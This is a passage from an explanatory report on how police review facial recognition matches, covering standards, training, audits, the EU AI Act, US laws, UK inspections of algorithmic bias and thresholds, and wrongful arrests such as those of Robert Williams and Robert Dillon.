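The experimental evidence that extra information biases people is stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking prevents this bias. Stewart and Kukucka found that a criminal record sways people's choices, which is a good reason to withhold such details. But neither their experiment nor the ones on scores compared sequential unmasking with an ordinary review, and recording an answer first did not fully protect the professionals in Ng's experiment.

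The method also needs suitable software or a colleague to control what the reviewer sees. Garvie notes in the NACDL article that candidates' photographs may appear with their arrest histories, in which case the reviewer reaches all four stages at once.

### Wording that cannot pass for an identification

The report has to give the reviewer's opinion without presenting a resemblance as an identification. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* (2023) provides five categories, from "strong support for different source" through "inconclusive" to "strong support for common source". It prohibits scales that use words such as "identification" or "exclusion". A force may divide the support categories more finely only if research shows that examiners can apply the finer ones reliably.

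This wording improves on "match", but it leaves the strength of the evidence vague. OSAC attaches no numbers to the categories, so "strong support" could describe a likelihood ratio of a million or the ratio of about 27 that Aggadi and colleagues calculated for one such opinion. OSAC acknowledges that little research has examined whether practitioners apply the categories consistently or how laypeople understand them. OSAC's *DM SAC Task Group Response to STRP Report 2022-S-0001* also records that the panel reviewing an earlier version expressed two views, one broadly in favour and one against.

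FISWG has drafted rules for investigative leads, which were open for public comment until 8 May 2026. Fitzgerald reports that every lead must include a disclaimer that the result "is not a positive identification" and that only further investigation can establish a person's involvement. Under the draft, investigators should call the result a lead and look for other evidence. They should not arrest anyone on the lead alone or rely on an eyewitness identification as the only corroboration.

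It is unclear whether FISWG has adopted the draft. OSAC's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page, which includes changes from August 2026, lists no standard devoted to investigative leads, either on the registry or in preparation. In 2023, FISWG had already sought comments on a guide to using such leads, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. Both drafts are numbered version 1, so the earlier one may never have been finished.

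The rule on eyewitnesses is the most valuable part of the draft. Fitzgerald explains why by comparing faces with fingerprints. If police find an innocent man through a fingerprint, he probably looks nothing like the culprit, so a witness has no special reason to pick him. But a face search makes an innocent man a suspect because he looks like the culprit. The witness then repeats the algorithm's mistake, and the investigator counts one piece of evidence as two.

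Suppose that witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up half the time, and pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time if he resembles the culprit no more than the others do. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, which raises a 5% chance of guilt to about 34%. If witnesses pick an innocent look-alike from a face search 40% of the time, a pick raises the odds by only a quarter, and the chance goes from 5% to about 6%. These rates are invented, but in field studies of 6,734 line-ups that Fitzgerald cites, witnesses picked someone police knew to be innocent 24% of the time.

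The disclaimer is based on expert agreement. Psychologists have tested how labels affect people who compare faces, but the experiments described earlier did not test whether a printed warning changes what an investigator does next.

### What standards require of reviewers and examiners

OSAC's draft *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) distinguishes awareness, competency and proficiency. Competent people have demonstrated the necessary skills before working alone, and proficient people continue to demonstrate them in further tests. Under the draft, reviewers should be proficient in the basics of facial comparison, using the tools and handling a case from start to finish, and competent in presenting evidence in court. Examiners should be proficient in all four areas.

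The draft recommends an aptitude test before hiring or training, a structured course, supervised casework, and regular tests afterwards. It does not specify a number of hours or a pass mark. It also suggests that examiners have a relevant degree or substantial work experience.

Almost five years later, OSAC still lists a standard for training facial reviewers and examiners to competency as under development, although its registry has included a training guideline for people who compare irises since December 2024. One obstacle is the lack of evidence that professional courses work. In 2023, OSAC called for tests of existing courses on operational staff, partly to get the data it needed to write a standard. Its draft guide on mentoring may prove more useful, since there are signs that weaker performers learn from stronger ones. Under the draft, mentors would give trainees feedback during courses,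 mock cases and supervised casework.

A force also can't rely on certification from the main professional association, the International Association for Identification (IAI), because it offers none in facial identification, according to its *Discipline Overview*. The IAI does say that skilled practitioners should spend at least half of their working time on facial identification. Fitzgerald reports an experiment by Heyer and colleagues whose results fit that advice. Professional reviewers who made 1 to 10 comparisons a day had an error rate of 24%, compared with 18% for those who made 11 to 50 and 10% for those who made more than 50. Novices had an error rate of 19%. The busiest reviewers may have been better from the start, so the figures don't prove that practice helped them, but they are a reason not to give the task to an officer who does it only occasionally.

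### How a proficiency test works

Ideal Innovations' *Facial Identification Proficiency Test No. 01-2022 Summary Report* (2022) reports the results of a proficiency test. The company, which also sells training, sent 20 pairs of photographs to 31 participants in various countries. Some images were poor quality and some faces were partly covered. Participants described the features they compared and answered on a five-point scale. They averaged 96.5% correct.

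That percentage excludes "inconclusive" answers. Of all 620 answers, 555 (89.5%) were correct, 46 were inconclusive and 19 were wrong. Nineteen people scored 100%, but only ten of them gave a definite answer on every pair, and one answered "inconclusive" on six pairs.

Declining to decide is often the right response to a bad picture. On the pair that produced the most "inconclusive" answers, 12 people declined and nobody was wrong. On another hard pair, only five declined and four were wrong. A reviewer who never commits to an answer makes no errors but is no use, and this scoring would not reveal that, so a force should look at both how often reviewers decline and how often they are wrong.

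Participants rarely made the errors that matter most for wrongful arrest. Half of the pairs in the answer key showed different people, and participants wrongly supported a match in 7 of 310 judgements (2.3%), with five of the 31 participants making all seven errors. Ideal Innovations cautions that the results don't measure the quality of the profession, because participants chose their own methods and some may have used the test as an exercise.

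The choice of faces is a bigger limitation for police. Nineteen of the 20 pairs showed white people and one showed Black men, so someone could pass without demonstrating any skill at comparing Black faces. Participants also compared only ready-made pairs, so the test did not cover searching a list of look-alikes or deciding whether to overrule an algorithm.

### The Detroit settlement

Binding rules can limit what police do with a match even if the reviewer has made a mistake. In June 2024 Detroit settled *Williams v. City of Detroit*, brought by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after a wrong match. According to the ACLU, which represented him, the settlement bars police from arresting someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold such a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links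 the person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The police also had to audit earlier cases where they used facial recognition to obtain arrest warrants, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit already had a directive that, as Fitzgerald summarises it, allowed searches only for serious crimes, barred low-quality images and required more than an eyewitness identification to support an arrest. The settlement's rule on line-ups applies earlier, preventing the witness from seeing the look-alike. This matters because a confident witness is hard for a detective, prosecutor or judge to disregard.

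Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

The settlement probably contributed to the decline, but the numbers don't show how much. It began before 2024, and lawsuits, publicity and the earlier directive may each have discouraged officers. The numbers also don't show that reviewers became more careful, since 91% fewer searches would have meant about 91% fewer wrong candidates even if the risk per search had stayed the same. Nobody has counted the crimes that the missing searches might have helped to solve.

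### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates both the design and the use of these systems, classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, including police searches of stored images. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments followed labels even when told to disregard them.

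Article 14 also has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't say that the second person must be unaware of the first person's conclusion. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a country can drop the requirement for searches that can lead to an arrest.

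A country that used the exception would still have to follow other articles. Article 12 requires these systems to log when each search took place, which database they searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. Article 26 bars police from arresting someone, or making any other decision that has an adverse legal effect on them, solely on the basis of a retrospective search.

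None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as biometric identification now start on 2 December 2027.

### Corroboration and disclosure laws in US states

In the United States, laws in Washington State (2020), Colorado (2022) and Maryland (2024) prohibit police from using a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest. Washington also prohibits facial recognition searches that use sketches. Maryland requires that a trained person independently verify the result and that the additional evidence be obtained independently.

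Unlike the Detroit settlement, a law that only bars arrests based solely on a match may allow police to show the candidate to a witness and count the witness's choice as the second piece of evidence. Maryland's wording gives a defence lawyer a better argument, since a line-up held only because of the search is hardly independent of it. But a court would have to accept that argument after the arrest, whereas Detroit police are not allowed to hold such a line-up.

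Disclosure laws let the defence examine the search. Washington and Colorado require agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition on them. Maryland prosecutors must disclose the systems and databases that police used, along with the results that led to further investigation. A New Jersey appeals court ordered similar disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023).

Without rules requiring disclosure, a defendant may never find out that police used facial recognition. Garvie explains in the NACDL article that applications for arrest warrants often do not mention the search. She suggests that lawyers request information about facial recognition whenever identity is in dispute and police have a picture of the culprit. The other faces on the candidate list could help the defence, because one of them might be the real culprit. Disclosure before trial comes too late to prevent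 an arrest, though it may discourage careless arrests if officers expect a lawyer to read the file.

### Whether a label changes what police do

Labels that say "investigative lead only" are already common. The Michigan State Police print one in capital letters at the top of their reports. The same principle applies to the FBI's system, where a search alone does not provide a positive identification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, wants the results of a human comparison to be treated as investigative leads only, too.

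Garvie argues in the NACDL article that the rule treating a match as only a lead is often not followed in practice. In many cases, she writes, the match was the main or only evidence of who committed the crime. Sometimes the "further investigation" was another look at the same two photographs. She adds that nobody has established how reliable the whole process is, from probe image to human decision, so an officer told to find more evidence cannot know how much more is needed. In Detroit, for example, the rules already prohibited arrests based solely on a match when police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

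Such cases show that a warning label can fail, but not how often. If a detective reads the label, checks an alibi and drops the candidate, no lawsuit follows and nobody hears about it. Measuring the label's effect would require comparing similar cases with and without it.

The better argument for stronger rules is that they depend less on the investigator's state of mind. A label relies on a detective to stay unconvinced by a photograph that looks just like the suspect. A ban on line-ups prohibits a specific action, and a supervisor can check the dates in the file to see whether the independent evidence came first. A log of every search, including unsuccessful ones, also shows which officers search most and which reviewers rarely reject a candidate.

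A rule requiring corroboration can become a formality unless it specifies what counts as corroboration. If a candidate has a 5% chance of being the culprit, a fact that is 20 times more probable if he is the culprit than if he isn't raises that chance only to about 51%. A car like his near the scene might be such a fact, and it would satisfy a rule that required only additional evidence. Stolen goods in his flat would be much stronger evidence. The rules also apply only to searches that someone records. If an officer runs a search informally and leaves it out of the warrant application, neither the supervisor nor the judge can tell that the line-up began with a look-alike chosen by software.

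## Audits and surveys of police use

Such rules protect a person wrongly suggested as a match only if officers know and follow them. Since 2025, Britain's Home Office, its data protection regulator and the policing inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS) have all examined whether officers do. Their reviews revealed a good deal about what staff know and record, but much less about how often reviewers pick the wrong person, because an auditor reading a case file usually can't tell who was really in the picture.

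### The 2026 inspection

Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood commissioned an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches in November 2025, when the government was about to publish tests showing bias in the Police National Database's algorithm. A year later, HMICFRS published the resulting 58-page report, with 16 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces, including the Metropolitan Police, in March and April 2026. Visits are a good way to find out how officers handle a match, but seven forces are too few to establish how common a problem is nationally.

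Police now make more than 300,000 search requests a year, about a fifth more than in 2024. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each that year, while several made fewer than 1,000.

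A high share of searches that return a possible match is weak evidence that searching works. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive matches or verifications in 4,006 searches, or 2%. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images. Most of the gap between 74% and 2% probably arises because the 74% counts searches that returned at least one possible match, while the 2% counts only matches that someone accepted. Worse pictures and unrecorded matches may also have lowered the Scottish figure.

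HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to judge. This is awkward for the inspectorate, which had earlier urged police to search more. Police chiefs welcomed that advice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The new report describes benefits, such as fewer public appeals that spread a suspect's picture through the media, but a force that doesn't record outcomes can't weigh these benefits against wrong matches.

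### What investigators thought a match meant

The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match. Some others did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the technology so heavily that they took what the report calls "inappropriate investigative action".

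Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches. Suppose half of a force's investigators are inexperienced, and 40% of them misunderstand what a match means, compared with 10% of the rest. A quarter of all investigators then misunderstand it. But if the inexperienced half makes three-quarters of the requests, about a third of results go to someone who misunderstands them.

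Existing guidance and training are mostly for the operators who run database searches. Investigators, who decide whether to make an arrest, get less of both. An operator can therefore correctly describe a candidate as a lead and pass the result to an investigator who thinks a "match" is a confirmed identification.

Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, summarises the finding more strongly, writing that some officers treated "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. The inspectors' phrase "small number of cases" better reflects how often they saw overreliance, although they could have seen only a fraction of it. The group also wrongly calls a similarity score a probability.

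A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the inspectors would look at whether wrongful arrests had occurred or were likely to have occurred (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any. According to police chiefs' documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. That is weak reassurance because many forces keep poor records, and Big Brother Watch cites two cases it describes as wrongful arrests.

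### Who checks the searches

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. LBC gives the police chiefs' figures on how many did so.

| What happened | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

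These figures add up to 43, the number of local forces in England and Wales, so each force presumably appears once. The headline figure of two compliant forces is a little unfair because it excludes forces that audited more than the minimum. Twelve forces did at least what the rule required, and the other 31 did not show that they had.

Even if a small force complied fully, its audit would reveal little. A force that makes 1,000 searches a year has to audit ten. If a tenth of its searches had a problem, a random sample of ten would miss it about 35% of the time. A force with 25,000 searches would check 250 and almost certainly notice. A fixed minimum of perhaps 50 records would be more useful than a percentage, and would require only 40 more checks a year from the smaller force.

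Incomplete logs are harder to fix by changing the sample, because an auditor can only choose from recorded searches. If officers tend to leave out hasty or informal searches, the audited files will look better than police searches as a whole.

### The Home Office survey

The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure.

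The respondents were 13% of eligible users, so there are about 6,000 such users. Those who replied may differ from the rest, so the percentages may be off by more than the three points or so expected if the Home Office had chosen respondents at random. Officers interested in facial recognition may be more likely to reply, which would make users look better informed than they are. Officers annoyed by a lack of training may also be more likely to reply, which would make training look rarer than it is.

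The next table shows how far this could change the results. It takes "nearly two-thirds" as 65% and "about a third" as 33%.

| Answer | Share of respondents | True share if people with this answer were half as likely to reply | True share if they were twice as likely to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled no training in the past year | 65% | 79% | 48% |
| Wrong or unsure about evidence | 33% | 50% | 20% |

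Even in the most favourable of these cases, one user in five was wrong or unsure about a basic rule. The survey is therefore good evidence that the problem is widespread, though not of its exact size.

Officers who recalled no training in the past year may have trained before then or forgotten a short online module. Being unsure about the rule is less dangerous than being wrong about it, because an officer who is unsure may ask.

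The survey covered people with access to the database, whom the College of Policing trains. Many of the investigators who receive their results have no such access, and the inspectors were more worried about these investigators. A survey of investigators could well produce worse figures, especially on the question about evidence.

The figures also weaken the government's main answer to the algorithm's bias. In December 2025, the *Summary* of the tests relied on "manual safeguards", in which a trained user and an investigator both look at every potential match. It added that police had reissued the training and guidance to remind users of these safeguards. Most of those who answered may not have counted the reminder as training; otherwise, they either never received it or soon forgot it.

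The 300,000 searches average about one a week for each of the 6,000 users. Some users probably do many and others none, and one search can involve many comparisons, but a typical user may still get little practice. In the experiment by Heyer and colleagues, professionals who made few comparisons a day had more than twice the error rate of those who made the most. Concentrating the work on fewer people might help as much as training all 6,000, though those results do not prove that practice caused the difference.

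### Recommendations on training and supervision

HMICFRS wants the College of Policing to review database users' training by the end of June 2027, and to add guidance on facial recognition to the national training programmes for investigators. By about the same date, every force should have its own policy, as some still have none and rely on limited national guidance. By December 2027, the Home Office should have a new national facial recognition system running, with mandatory training for its users. HMICFRS also asks for clear supervision of officers' searches.

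Extending the training to investigators is the most promising of these steps. The professional courses that researchers have tested mostly failed to make people better at comparing faces, but an investigator mainly needs to learn that a match is not evidence and must be corroborated. A course can teach that in minutes, and a short quiz can check it. It is less certain that investigators will act on it, since people in experiments followed labels they had been told to ignore. Supervisors can check whether investigators do so by comparing the date of an arrest with the date of the first independent evidence.

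The police chiefs' lead for the database, Amanda Blakeman, said work was already under way on the areas the recommendations cover.

### What the stricter threshold cost

The dispute over the national threshold shows most clearly what police gain and lose when searches return fewer candidates. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the Police National Database uses. At a threshold of 0.8, it measured how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery still returned a candidate. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates by ethnic group.

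| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong candidate | Number per 100,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 40 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 4,000 |
| Black | 5.5% | 5,500 |

The rates depend on the setting, since the same searches returned nobody from any group at 0.9. A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes the rates as coming from "a lower setting".

The test gallery held about 180,000 photographs, and the real one holds 19 million. If every comparison were independent and the two galleries had the same mix of people, the rates would rise to about 4% for white suspects and 99% or more for Asian and Black suspects. The real rates are probably lower because the comparisons are not independent, but the calculation suggests that, at 0.8, police can expect a list of wrong candidates almost every time they search for a Black or Asian suspect who has never been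 in custody. The gap between the percentages shrinks in a large gallery only because no rate can exceed 100%. The average number of wrong faces per search would still be more than a hundred times higher for Black suspects than for white suspects.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their stricter threshold may have lasted only weeks, since Biometric Update's account of the inspection has it introduced and reversed in November 2024. The chiefs acknowledge in their documents that the stricter setting greatly reduced the bias across race, age and sex, but the documents also record complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

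At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means that searches with a potential match dropped from 14,000 to 3,500. How much this harmed investigations depends on how many of the missing 10,500 lists included the right person. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost the right person in about 8% of searches, whereas police lost three-quarters of their lists. Either true matches score much lower with real footage than with good photographs, or most of the missing lists contained only wrong people.

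Police could have investigated which explanation was right by running a few hundred searches at both settings and following up the candidates who appeared only at the lower one. A random sample of 200 such searches would have shown the share with a correct candidate to within about seven percentage points, provided that investigators could establish the truth without relying on the match. The stricter setting would have hidden about 1,000 suspects a month if 10% of the lists had included the suspect and over 6,000 if 60% had, and a reasonable person might choose a different threshold in each case.

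The decision also depended on who could complain. Detectives notice when a search returns nothing, but people wrongly listed never learn of it if the reviewer rejects them, and may not be told why even if police question them. Forces therefore had a strong say in the reversal, while the people more likely to be listed wrongly, above all Black women, had almost none. Victims of unsolved crimes also have an interest in the lower setting, and some of them belong to the same groups. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

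The regulator could not speak for them because it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had known for over a year.

### The threshold and the algorithm now

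Officials keep the current threshold secret, but the published results narrow it down. According to the *Summary*, at the police's operational setting the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, it put the right person first in only 91.9%. Nearly all of the people missed at 0.9 came first when no threshold was applied, so the threshold had excluded them. The setting that police used in late 2025 was therefore almost certainly below 0.9, in the range where the bias appears.

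Police might have reduced the bias by updating the software. The database runs version 5.5 although version 5.9 is available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec, which sells the software, says its later versions are more accurate and much less biased, but an update would have needed its own test and a new threshold.

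The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. In late 2025 it planned operational tests for early 2026. By November 2026, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* was reporting that forces would get the algorithm in 2027. The government also plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments.

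The *Summary* says that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had such a setting for false candidates, since it returned none at 0.9. Police gave up their stricter setting because it produced too few leads. The new algorithm is an improvement if it finds many more true matches at a setting where demographic groups fare equally, and if police keep that setting.

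"No significant variation" also means only that the test did not detect a difference. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm on the same Metropolitan Police dataset. If a test like this runs 1,000 searches per group for people who are not in the gallery and returns no false candidates, the true rate for any group could still be as high as about 0.3%, and searching 19 million photographs would multiply that rate. Only a test on a much larger gallery could rule out a difference between groups that matters in practice.

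### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits whether police comply with data protection law. Its auditors read policies, interview staff, inspect records and watch demonstrations of the software. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* calls the results of its first five audits mixed and says significant improvements are still needed. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the auditors made 107 recommendations and that forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

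Forces did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches of stored images. Greater Manchester Police, for example, was rated "reasonable" for live cameras but only "limited" for retrospective searches, because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who did what. Forces have probably written more careful rules for live cameras because these attract protests and press coverage, while retrospective searches are older and far less visible.

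The ICO wants forces to log every use, set standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) also called for routine tests for bias and said forces could strengthen staff training.

The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live cameras, none urgent. The force still received a "reasonable" rating for both. Such a rating reflects whether procedures exist, but is little evidence of whether a particular candidate match got a careful review.

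In that audit, staff said they search the national database only if the force's own system, Reveal, has found no match. This is sensible if it avoids unnecessary searches of a larger gallery, but it leaves suspects who are less likely to be in the national database, which raises the risk of a wrong match. Suppose that 60% of all suspects have a photograph in the national database, that 40% are in both databases, and that the local search finds nine in ten of those 40%. Only about 38% of the remaining suspects would be in the national database. A reviewer who has learned from searches without this filtering how far to trust the top candidate will trust it too much in these national searches.

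### Federal training in the United States

American auditors found similar gaps earlier. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services. All seven at first required no training, and staff ran about 60,000 searches under those conditions. Of the 196 people at the FBI who had used one service, only ten had completed training in facial recognition. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training, and the FBI said it intended to.

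In December 2023 the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, announced an interim policy that a facial recognition result alone cannot prove identity. Such a policy addresses the misunderstanding that British inspectors later found, but staff still need to know about it.

The American figure comes from training records, so it is more reliable than the British survey, which relied on memory. Neither shows that trained staff made fewer mistakes. The tested courses improved face comparison so little that a force could raise attendance from 5% to 100% without making its reviewers much more accurate.

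### Why a file check gives no error rate

If an auditor compares the faces again, the number of times she disagrees with the reviewer is a poor measure of the reviewer's errors, because she makes mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer has accepted 1,000 candidates, of whom 900 are right and 100 wrong. An auditor who accepts 80% of true matches and rejects 80% of wrong ones would dispute 180 of the right candidates and 80 of the wrong ones. Counting those disputes as errors would give an error rate of 26%, when the real one is 10%. She would also approve 20 wrong candidates, and more if she tends to be fooled by the same look-alikes as the reviewer.

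Court outcomes help show whether some matches were right. A suspect found with the stolen goods was probably the right person. But prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, so a dropped case doesn't prove that the match was wrong. Court outcomes also don't show which suspects a reviewer rejected from the list.

HMICFRS wants police chiefs to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect on their searches. Counts of searches, accepted candidates and arrests would be useful but would not show the error rate. To measure it, a force could slip searches with known answers into ordinary work, as researchers did with 23 fingerprint examiners. If the force searched a photograph of a volunteer who had never been in custody, the real algorithm would return candidates from the real gallery, all of them wrong. Searching a different photograph of someone whose custody image is in the database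 would test whether reviewers find true matches.

Giving each of the 6,000 users one hidden test a year, with half the tests of each kind, would add about 2% to the number of searches. The results would measure the national rate at which reviewers accept someone from a list of wrong candidates to within about two percentage points, but would not be enough to grade any single reviewer. Someone would have to stop each test before an accepted name reached an investigator, because the people on the list would be real.

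## Wrongful arrests and where the review failed

Unlike in most files an auditor reads, the suspect's innocence is usually clear in wrongful arrests that become public, and lawyers or reporters have pieced together some of what happened between the search and the arrest. Most of the details below come from the arrested people's side, and courts have tested few of them, so police accounts matter where they exist.

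### Robert Williams and the warning in capital letters

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. According to a complaint by the ACLU's Michigan branch that Michigan Public (2020) describes, police apparently did nothing to identify the thief for about five months. They then sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned a photograph of Robert Williams from an expired driving licence.

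The resulting report carried the state police's usual warning, in bold capitals, that the result was only a lead. Detroit police summarized the result in their own report as "Facial Recognition came back with a hit", according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

A detective then tried to corroborate the match with a photo line-up. But the witness, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, was a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same footage. The contractor was in effect a second reviewer, comparing Williams's photograph with the same poor images that the software had used. The ACLU says the detective's warrant application omitted facts that would have shown the judge how unreliable the search and the line-up were. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, ten months after the search, and held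 him for about 30 hours.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Detroit's city attorney acknowledged police misconduct in Williams's arrest and said new protocols would prevent similar events. Williams's lawyers considered those protocols too weak, and the settlement they later won bars line-ups based on facial recognition leads unless independent evidence already links the person to the crime.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

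In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police came to suspect Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Dillon's lawsuit against the police, describes the investigation almost day by day. The police have not yet answered its allegations at trial.

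An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance video as it played on a computer screen. The suspect's face was small, turned away and partly in shadow. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office received these pictures, not the original video. A sergeant there ran the search and, according to the investigator's notes, replied that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." The lawyers believe the reply contained no warning, no other candidates and no comment on picture quality.

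The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man. The sergeant may have searched FACES, a police database run by the Pinellas County sheriff that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. A database that large can easily contain several strangers who score high. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) names FACES as the system used, and ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. However, the amended complaint a month later drops him and refers only to "an FRT database".

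The investigator telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Other evidence pointed away from him too:

| Evidence in the file | How strongly it pointed away from Dillon |
|---|---|
| The restaurant manager knew the suspect as a regular customer | Strongly, because Dillon lived more than 300 miles away |
| Number-plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date | Weakly, because readers miss cars and a visitor can use another one |
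| Dillon described a prominent facial scar | Strongly if the original video was sharp enough to show one, otherwise hardly at all |

None of this reached the judge, according to the ACLU's complaint. The judge read that the manager had picked Dillon from a line-up of six photographs. The manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure", but she had been busy on the night of the crime, more than two months earlier. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

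Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. The case file had no new entries for the six months before the investigator applied for the warrant, so time pressure does not explain the mistakes.

The police forces involved blame one another or decline to comment. Jacksonville Beach police first said that the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Jacksonville Today (2026) reported that after Dillon sued, they followed their lawyer's advice and declined to comment. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas sheriff's office said that search results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely solely on one.

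Those last two statements do not address the main problem, because the officer relied on a confident witness as well as the search. Jacksonville Beach's written policy called results "strictly investigative leads" and required the force to make its "own identity determination", but it did not define that term. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a line-up met the requirement.

### Why a line-up repeats the search's mistake

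In a photo line-up, police show a witness the suspect's photograph among photographs of "fillers", people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent and his photograph doesn't stand out, a witness who guesses will pick him from six photographs about one time in six.

A candidate from a facial recognition search stands out in a lineup because the software selected him for looking like the offender. Police chose the fillers to look like the candidate, so they are likely to resemble the offender less than he does.

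For example, suppose that resemblance between faces behaves like a correlation, and that the candidate's face has a correlation of 0.8 with the offender's and with each filler's. If the fillers differ from the candidate in random ways, their faces have a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the offender's. A witness who remembers the offender and picks the closest face will therefore usually pick the candidate. A better memory protects the candidate only if it lets the witness notice that he is the wrong man. Otherwise it makes the mistake more likely, because a witness with no memory of the offender would spread the guesses evenly.

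Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* cites Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, for the same conclusion. He says victims who see these pictures are highly likely to identify someone, even if the identification is false.

Police could try to choose fillers who look as much like the offender as the candidate does. An officer could not easily do this by hand, because the software searched millions of faces to find the candidate. Running the same search on photographs of people who were in prison when the crime happened might produce suitable fillers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a witness's choice would still be weak evidence of whether the candidate or someone who looks like him committed the crime.

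### Jalil Richardson and two witnesses

A second witness is a weaker check on a facial recognition match than one might expect. In April 2025 a man paid $30,000 for a stolen car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition, and the search led to Jalil Richardson, who lives almost 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer and his brother, who was there for the sale, then each picked Richardson from a line-up.

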